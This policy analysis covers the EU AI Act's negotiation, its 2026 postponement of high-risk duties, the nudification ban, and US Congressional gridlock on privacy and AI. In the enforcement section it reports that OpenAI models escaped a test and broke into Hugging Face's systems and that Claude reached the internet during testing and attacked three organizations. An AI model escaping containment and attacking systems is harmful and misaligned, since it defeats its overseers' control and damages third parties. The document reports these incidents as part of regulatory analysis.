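Ministers from the EU's 27 member states gave final approval to the AI Act on May 21, 2024, four days after Colorado's governor signed that state's first AI act. The EU had taken 37 months to pass its law, compared with four weeks for Colorado's legislature. Both laws cover software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and lawmakers in both places postponed the duties for such software before any company had to follow them.

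### Three years of negotiation

The European Commission's proposal of April 21, 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as "social scoring" by governments, required developers to tell users that a chatbot is a machine, and left most other systems alone. The strictest duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which included software for hiring, lending, education and policing, and safety parts in products such as medical devices. Developers would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight, and before selling a system they would have to show that it meets the rules. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission adapted this approach from EU product safety law.

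| Step | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 21, 2021 | |
| Council's position | December 6, 2022 | Unanimous |
| Parliament's position | June 14, 2023 | 499 for, 28 against, 93 abstentions |
| Trilogue deal | December 8, 2023 | Provisional agreement |
| Parliament's final vote | March 13, 2024 | 523 for, 46 against, 49 abstentions |
| Council's final approval | May 21, 2024 | Unanimous |

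The Council and Parliament disagreed most about policing. Governments wanted to let the police use live facial recognition in public places, while Parliament voted to ban it. Parliament also wanted some organizations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it.

A second dispute arose late over the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions that would help Mistral, while large technology companies lobbied both publicly and covertly.

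The final trilogue began on December 6, 2023, with a session of about 22 hours, and ended shortly before midnight on December 8. Parliament got the assessments of effects on people's rights and binding rules for large models. Governments kept live facial recognition for a few purposes, such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack, usually with permission from a judge or an independent authority.

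France held out for several more weeks, but all 27 governments endorsed the text on February 2, 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended lighter rules as a way to keep Europe independent of American companies.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. These models had no obvious place in it, because the same language model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Reuel and Undheim (2024) explain in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that general-purpose models fell outside the original categories because they mostly enable other products and don't necessarily cause harm directly.

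Governments had noticed the gap before the public did. The Council had been working on its position for months when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it adopted that position six days later. The Council's text would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but it left the Commission to decide later how they would apply. Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could respond to ChatGPT. Its June 2023 text required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) calls Parliament's text the only draft with detailed rules on such models.

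The December compromise put models into two tiers. Every general-purpose model carries some duties, and the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", carry more. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) summarizes the basic duties, which are lighter for free and open-source models:

| Type of model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Document the model, give instructions to companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data |
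| General-purpose, free and open-source | Follow copyright law and publish the summary |
| With systemic risk, whether open or closed | All the general-purpose duties, plus test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations in total. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk,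 and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

### How good the late rules are

Reuel and Undheim argue that lawmakers could add these rules only because negotiations were still open. If the models had become popular after the Act passed, they write, the law might have been largely ineffective against them. This is good evidence that a slow process can take in new information, but Reuel and Undheim underrate the option of passing a law in 2022 and amending it later. The EU has since amended the Act in about eight months.

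A separate amendment on large models might still have failed. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules, and with one more government they could probably have blocked a proposal on that subject alone. To block the rules in December 2023, they would have had to reject the whole AI Act, which they otherwise supported, a few months before a European election. The slow process therefore helped supporters of the rules by leaving time to write them and by attaching them to a law that governments wanted to pass.

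The computing threshold is the most criticized part of the Act. Reuel and Undheim ask what happens if better methods produce the same abilities with fewer calculations. They also expect developers to split their work into several models just below the threshold, but this may be less of a problem than they fear, since several smaller models usually can't replace one larger one. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, although Reuel and Undheim thought nobody could update it.

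*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the harder problem that a count of training calculations misses the work a model does while answering. Developers used to improve models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but they now also gain a lot from later training and from letting a model work longer on each answer. If many cheaper models become dangerous, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, will have to decide which ones to assign its limited staff to.

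The threshold is practical because a company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins and a regulator can check the figure. No test of dangerous abilities was that dependable in 2023. The threshold was a reasonable first filter, provided the Commission revises it and uses its power to add models that fall below it.

The rules added late have also kept to their timetable better than the older ones. Duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, as planned, while the high-risk duties, which lawmakers had debated since 2021, were not ready on time. Independent experts, with help from about 1,000 participants, wrote a voluntary code of practice explaining how companies could comply with the general-purpose duties. It was due in May but appeared on July 10, about three weeks before those duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

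### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its training data must be sufficiently representative. Technical standards are supposed to turn these phrases into steps engineers can follow, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organizations to finish by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the law.

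The European Commission cited both delays when it proposed the amendment in November 2025, and warned that they could significantly raise compliance costs. The same reasons appear in the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, work on the standards was still under way after Parliament and the Council approved the postponement.

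Companies and governments had also been pressing for a delay. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that month. In November France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk duties, and the Commission issued its proposal almost immediately afterward.

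The missing standards are a good reason for the new dates, because companies could not use standards that did not exist. They do not explain the rest of the amendment, which narrows the definition of a safety component, extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and moves most rules on AI in machinery into a separate law. A wish to help European industry explains these changes better. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) connect the proposal to growing geopolitical competition and write that the Act's claim to be "future-proof" is arguably already wavering.

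| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2, 2026 |

### Eight months from proposal to law

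The Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025, and the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, a little over seven months after the proposal, so the EU amended the Act about five times as fast as it had passed it. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reports that both institutions wanted to finish before August 2, when the original duties would begin. The amendment took effect six days before that date.

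The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, but other bodies examined the proposal and changed it. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that members of Parliament insisted on fixed dates so that companies could plan. But the fixed dates also gave companies the longest delay that the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready early.

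In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected to a plan to stop registering some systems used in high-risk areas that their developers consider harmless. The final law keeps the register but asks for less information. The Commission had also wanted to end companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. The final law still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

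Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The final vote on June 16 was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the final vote by party and country. The center-right European People's Party voted almost unanimously in favor, as did 114 of the 129 Socialists who took part. Most of The Left voted against. Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions, and 57 of the 73 French members who took part abstained. The record does not include their reasons. The large centrist groups that had backed the original Act also supported the amendment.

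### The dispute over the delay

Digital rights groups, including EDRi, opposed the Commission's plans from the start as a retreat from existing protections. They object that people turned down because of faulty software will wait another 16 months for the Act's safeguards. The institutions asking for more time were partly responsible for the delay, since governments had failed to appoint their authorities on schedule.

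The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's regulation, the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software usually changes too often for that to last, but the exemption gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and to put off improving them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

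Defenders of the amendment answer that enforcing the duties before the standards existed would have forced companies to guess what the law required, then pay to comply again once the standards appeared. Large companies could afford that more easily than small ones. The amendment also leaves most of the duties in place. According to the National Law Review, it would be a mistake to treat it as a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe.

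The defenders are right that a delay was needed, but they may be wrong about its length. The Commission's first plan would have ended the delay once the standards were ready. Parliament could also have limited the exemption to products launched by the original date, which would have protected existing products without rewarding companies for launching new ones early.

### The ban on nudification

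In the same eight months, lawmakers added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on "nudification" systems, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic sexual or naked image. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the ban to the Grok scandal, which had also led Ofcom to investigate X in January.

The ban covers systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), selling a system is illegal if its purpose is to produce these images. It is also illegal if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without major technical changes, and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate steps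 to prevent this. People and businesses that use a system break the rule only if their purpose is to make such material.

An app that advertises undressing people is therefore clearly illegal, while a general image generator with good filters is legal even if someone occasionally gets around them. Regulators and courts will have to decide how good the filters must be, which leaves the law uncertain. But a stricter rule might have banned almost every image generator, and a looser one would have covered only companies that admit what their product is for.

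This ban was a routine update that added a new practice to an existing list of prohibited ones. The EU responded to Grok in about half a year, which is fast for a legislature with so many veto players. It could act quickly partly because hardly anyone was willing to defend the practice, and a bill amending the Act was already moving through Parliament.

### The first enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models

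Developers of general-purpose models had to follow the rules for a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

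Two incidents tested the new powers almost immediately. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

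The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. In early December the Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies.

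Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents at all, because both happened during testing. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) sets out three exclusions that matter here:

- The Act does not cover systems and models that someone develops and uses only for scientific research.
- It does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.
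- Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale.

The scientific exclusion is unlikely to help a company that develops models to sell. The other two depend heavily on whether the model was already on the market. If it was, the company was testing an existing product and has a weaker claim to either exclusion. If not, the company can argue that it had no duties under the Act yet.

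The Commission has an answer in the Act's text, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act exempted everything before release. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also argue that an agent attacking a real company's computers is no longer in a laboratory test. This argument seems weaker, because the exception for real-world testing was meant for planned trials, and neither company intended its models to escape.

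Haste explains only part of the dispute. The 2021 proposal had no explicit research exemption. The Council and Parliament each added one during the long negotiations, mainly to protect researchers and inventors, before many people worried that a model might do damage during a test. In late 2023, negotiators wrote rules for the most powerful models without clearly reconciling them with those exemptions. Academic researchers face a similar uncertainty because the Act may apply to their work despite the exemptions. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often does not account for how they work.

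If the companies' reading is right, the Act has a serious gap. A developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have no obligations to the AI Office under these rules, even though the model might still break into other people's systems. The Act is built on product safety law, which is based on the assumption that harm begins when a product is sold. That assumption fits toys and elevators better than software that can reach the internet from a laboratory.

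Even with clear powers, the AI Office has limited resources. Forty of its 140 staff work on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced a plan to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). In an open letter summarized by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of Parliament complain that the strictest duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They ask for staff and tools to check those declarations, and for the Commission to go as far as fines and removal from the market if necessary.

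In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues found broad agreement among 29 European specialists in AI policy that whether AI rules stayed useful would depend more on enforcement than on the rules' technical details. Very few of those surveyed came from industry, so the result mainly reflects the views of officials, academics and campaigners.

### Whether the broad bargain lasted

The high-risk duties have done badly on the measure of durability used for the other laws. The EU suspended them within two years of the Act taking effect, before they applied to anyone. The bans that began in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models remain in force with few changes.

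Broad agreement on the Act did not protect its original start date, because its supporters changed their minds. The main centrist groups voted for the Act and later for the delay, and the governments that had unanimously approved the Act also adopted the delay. Having many veto players protects a law much less when most of them change position in the same direction, as they did after 2024, when worries about Europe's economic growth became more urgent.

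The long negotiation also made it hard for companies to plan. Those that prepared early for August 2026 spent money on duties that would not apply for another 16 months, while those that waited risked missing the deadline until the trilogue deal of May 7. The new dates became official only on July 24.

Still, the EU compares favorably with Colorado in one respect. It has postponed its high-risk duties but kept almost all of them, whereas Colorado postponed its act and then removed the duty of care and the impact assessments. The need for a wide coalition may have prevented a repeal in the EU, or most governments may still want these duties and have objected only to the timetable. The Commission did not propose a repeal, so nobody has tested either explanation.

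The GDPR took even longer to negotiate than the AI Act, but it began on its planned date because it relied mostly on existing regulators and companies did not need new technical standards to comply. The AI Act depended on both new authorities and new standards. The Commission ordered the standards while the law's text was still changing, so the people writing them had the final text for less than a year before their original deadline. Lawmakers settled what companies must do over three years of bargaining, but they never made the start date depend on whether the standards were finished. The new date, December 2, 2027, does not depend on that either.

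## What happens when no law passes: privacy and AI in the US Congress

The EU and Colorado both passed AI laws and then had to postpone them. The US Congress has never passed a general law on either AI or personal data. Companies still have to follow rules on both, which come from old federal statutes, state legislatures, courts and presidents.

### Three attempts at a privacy law

Members of both parties have said for years that the country needs a general privacy law, so their failure to pass one counts as gridlock. They disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state law (preemption) and whether people should be able to sue companies that break the rules. Businesses want a single national standard that only government agencies can enforce. Consumer groups and many Democrats want states to be free to pass stricter laws, and they doubt that agencies can police the whole economy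 without private lawsuits.

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in June 2022 (WilmerHale, 2022). As a compromise, the bill would have overridden most state privacy laws but preserved sixteen categories of state law and specific statutes such as Illinois's biometric data law (Congressional Research Service, 2022). It would have let people sue, but only from two years after it passed. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

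The full House never voted on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency, but two Democrats stopped the bill without a Republican filibuster. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House and a Californian, would not schedule a vote because the bill might weaken California's privacy law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, thought the bill gave individuals too weak a right to sue. A speaker or committee chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, even though the Constitution gives neither a veto.

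In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released a draft called the American Privacy Rights Act. The Congressional Research Service (2024) found that it borrowed heavily from the 2022 bill but treated small businesses, children and private lawsuits differently. Republicans, who by then controlled the House, disliked the draft's civil rights provisions. The sponsors removed those provisions in June, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected, and McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee's vote shortly before it was to begin.

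House Republicans wrote the next bill by themselves. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*. A comparison by ITIF, a think tank that favors full preemption, sets out how far it moved from the earlier bills (ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026)):

| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
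|---|---|---|---|
| **State privacy laws** | Overridden, with exceptions | Overridden, with exceptions | Overridden |
| **Private lawsuits** | Limited | Limited | None |
| **Data a company may collect** | What is "necessary and proportionate" to the product | The same | What is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" |
| **Checks on harmful algorithms** | Required | None in the last draft | None |
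| **One-step opt-out from all data transfers** | Yes | Yes | A study of the idea |

ITIF considers the 2026 bill a vast improvement because it costs businesses less. Null (2026) calls it a major step back in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*. At a hearing in June, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the 2022 bill, objected that the 2026 bill would stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), two Republicans doubted whether clicking "yes" on an unread policy amounts to consent. A bill with no Democratic support could not get 60 votes in the Senate, and this one will lapse in January when this Congress ends.

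Delay has made the dispute over preemption harder to settle. Five states had general privacy laws when the 2022 bill appeared, and 22 had them by June 2026. Each new state law gives national companies another reason to want a federal law, but it also means more members of Congress have a law in their own state to defend. As a result, more people now want a deal, although fewer would accept the terms of the last one.

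### What governs personal data instead

Congress has regulated privacy one industry at a time and has mostly let states add their own rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025). Federal health privacy rules, for example, apply to doctors, hospitals and insurers but not to most health apps. When the therapy app BetterHelp shared customers' details with Facebook and other advertisers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to rely on a general 1938 ban on deceptive business practices. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million in 2023. The FTC could accuse the company of deception because it had promised to keep the information private, and the charge would have been much harder to bring without that promise.

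Courts have applied other old laws in odd ways. In 1988 Congress barred video rental shops from revealing what their customers watched, after a newspaper obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. Lawyers now use that law against websites that put Facebook's tracking code next to video clips. In 2024 and 2025 federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the law protects someone who had only signed up for a website's newsletter. A company that loses such a case can owe $2,500 to each person, while a company that sells a record of which medical articles someone reads may not have broken any federal law. This is an unusual form of policy drift, because judges have updated part of a law that Congress left alone.

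Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the journalist Casey Newton's argument that Congress also debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules, which left judges and juries as the main regulators. Juries can compensate people for past harm, but they cannot write a code of practice for a whole industry.

### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

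In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, senators tied this moratorium to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, and then abandoned that compromise. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

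Many senators who voted to remove the moratorium still wanted to preempt state AI laws on other terms, so the vote did not show a consensus in favor of those laws. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he knew it would lose. The filibuster does not apply to budget bills, so the majority party could have kept the moratorium if enough of its members had agreed. But Republicans who cared about child safety or states' powers would not go along with those who cared most about the AI industry.

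President Trump's December executive order against state AI laws created a task force to challenge them in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so. The administration has had more success with informal pressure. This pressure helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida, according to David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026).

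The administration has also had to improvise when new models worried it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered requiring a government review before companies released such models, but its June order made the review voluntary. CSIS notes that a federal testing center already had agreements with five leading developers, and that on June 12 the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. These actions fit Ackerman's prediction that presidents would act by decree when legislators were deadlocked, but the decrees placed few lasting duties on developers.

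### The federal AI bills of 2026

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress produced at least four serious proposals on the most powerful AI models:

| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act** (House draft, June) | Public safety frameworks and audits twice a year for large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on the development of models for three years |
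| **FRONTIER Act** (House bill, July) | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Sets uniform national standards, but with narrower preemption than the June draft |
| **Senate draft** (September) | A duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and a government power to block unsafe releases | Overrides state AI laws |
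| **SAFE AI Act** (House outline, November) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models | Lets states adopt stronger rules |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on the June draft. It ran to 269 pages because it also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and existing federal AI programs. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the core duties covered only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not laws on how people use one. Colorado's rules on hiring and lending software would therefore probably have survived. The draft would have preempted California's requirement to publish summaries of training data,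 according to a document from Trahan's office.

The same document described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that similar national duties would replace them and state attorneys general could still enforce those duties. Critics saw little difference between that and preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, so states could no longer set stricter rules. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It also had opponents on the right, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation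 bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan answered with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which separated the rules on advanced models from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A policy director at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, had worried about the June version but praised the new one for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Seven weeks of objections had made the bill easier to support, as Madison would have hoped, but it had not become law.

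In the Senate, Cruz worked with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft went further than the House bills by letting the government block a model's release, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting on a role for government experts. Nobody had published the draft, so these descriptions come from aides and a lobbyist. Cruz had already canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

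Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Twelve days later, News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

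Beyer released the SAFE AI Act outline on November 19 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That wording meets Carson's objection but gives up what the White House and much of the industry want most from a federal law. The sponsors had not yet published the text and were still asking for comments on it.

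All of these proposals would give the largest developers a legal duty to deal with catastrophic risk, and each of the three House proposals has supporters in both parties. The main dispute is over what happens to state law, as it was with privacy. Whether this counts as gridlock depends on how one treats members who say Congress should pass an AI law but mainly mean a law to cancel other laws. The sponsors of these bills, at least, do seem to agree that developers need federal duties.

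### The law that did pass

Congress has agreed on a narrower AI problem. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed the act as the only enacted law in its tracker of selected federal AI legislation.

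Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced the bill in June 2024. The Democratic-controlled Senate passed it without opposition that December, but the session ended before the Republican House voted. They reintroduced it in January 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers but still needed Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

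The bill's subject helped it pass, because hardly anyone wanted to defend the people who make these images, just as hardly anyone in Europe defended nudification apps. The bill also avoided the two disputes that had stopped the privacy bills, since it has no clause overriding state law and creates no new right to sue. In January 2026 the Senate passed a companion bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images, but Steptoe's list of enacted laws in August did not include it.

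The law has flaws even though it passed almost unanimously. EFF warned that its removal rules cover more images than its criminal ban and have weak protection against false reports, so platforms may delete lawful images in their rush to comply. The platforms' duty to remove images began only in May 2026, so it is too early to know how often this happens.

### Democratic chambers and a Republican president

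*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press report from election night in November that Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. Democrats will control both chambers from January. On the scale that Baumgartner and colleagues use, the government will go from weakly unified to strongly divided. Their findings suggest that Congress will pass fewer important laws, although it passes so few AI laws that their number cannot fall much.

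Democrats will gain control of committees, hearings and the schedule for votes. They can demand documents and testimony from AI companies without the president's consent. But to pass a law, they need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps the veto. Overriding it would take Republican votes in both chambers, including at least 29 in the House even if Democrats won 261 seats there, the top of an early estimate.

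Hashim (2026) expects a law anyway. The morning after the election, he predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that in the first months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act that required testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Republicans will defy Trump more readily after such a defeat, companies will soften their opposition, and Trump might sign. Omer Tene, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, also expects new momentum and thinks Congress will draw on laws from Democratic states. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait until 2028.

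Others are more cautious. According to Newsroom America's summary, Newton warns that regulating AI companies is harder than restricting data centers, which voters did in at least 38 places. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Democrats are divided. Bernie Sanders and other progressives want to curb the development of superintelligence and pause new data centers. Scott Peters, a moderate who helped release the June draft, told Politico that the debate so far was "pretty devoid of fact".

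Hashim probably overstates how little Democrats will need to compromise, because the president's signature matters as much as before. But a deal is possible, since Trump wants to override state AI laws, which only Congress can do for him, and Democrats want binding national duties. If the talks fail, the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain, and new Democratic governors can add to them. Deadlock therefore hurts the White House more than it hurts most Democrats, which should improve the terms Democrats can get. It also gives some Democrats a reason to wait for the next president instead of making a deal.

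### Britain had the votes and no AI act

Sometimes no law passes even when no veto player could block one. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and that July it won a Commons majority of more than 170 seats. Britain still has no general AI act. The opposition could not have blocked one, and the Lords could at most have delayed it.

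Ministers chose to hold back on an AI bill because they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and, by early 2025, also wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. After a long fight with the Lords that year over AI and copyright, they could see how many amendments an AI bill would attract. The previous Conservative government also had a majority, and in 2023 it decided to rely on existing regulators instead of a new law.

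Britain makes up for the lack of an AI law much as the United States does. Ofcom applies the Online Safety Act to some chatbots, the data protection regulator applies its own rules, and a government institute tests new models by agreement with their developers. But no lower level of government in Britain can regulate AI developers as California can. We can't tell from one case how often governments with the power to act choose not to, but Britain gives a reason to doubt that ending the filibuster would by itself produce an American AI law, since the same hopes for investment and worries about competitors would remain.

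### What waiting costs and what it saves

Congress's delay most clearly harms people in the 28 states without a general privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, told the June hearing that whether Americans' data is protected "depends entirely on which state they're in". State laws on AI developers, by contrast, can benefit people in every state, for example if California's law leads a company to handle a dangerous model more carefully.

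Businesses complain most about conflicting state duties, but a developer can obey the AI laws of New York, California and Illinois by following the strictest rule on each point. CSIS found that the three laws do differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while the other two states only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. These differences add to developers' legal bills.

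In 2022, ITIF estimated that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost companies up to $112 billion a year outside their home states, but it assumed that all 50 states would pass one. In a 2026 comparison, ITIF praised the SECURE Data Act for following the consensus among state laws. If the states largely agree, companies need to change less from one state to the next, and the patchwork is probably cheaper than ITIF estimated.

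Rules made by presidents are also easy to undo. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in both chambers. The order's computing threshold still inspired the thresholds in several state bills.

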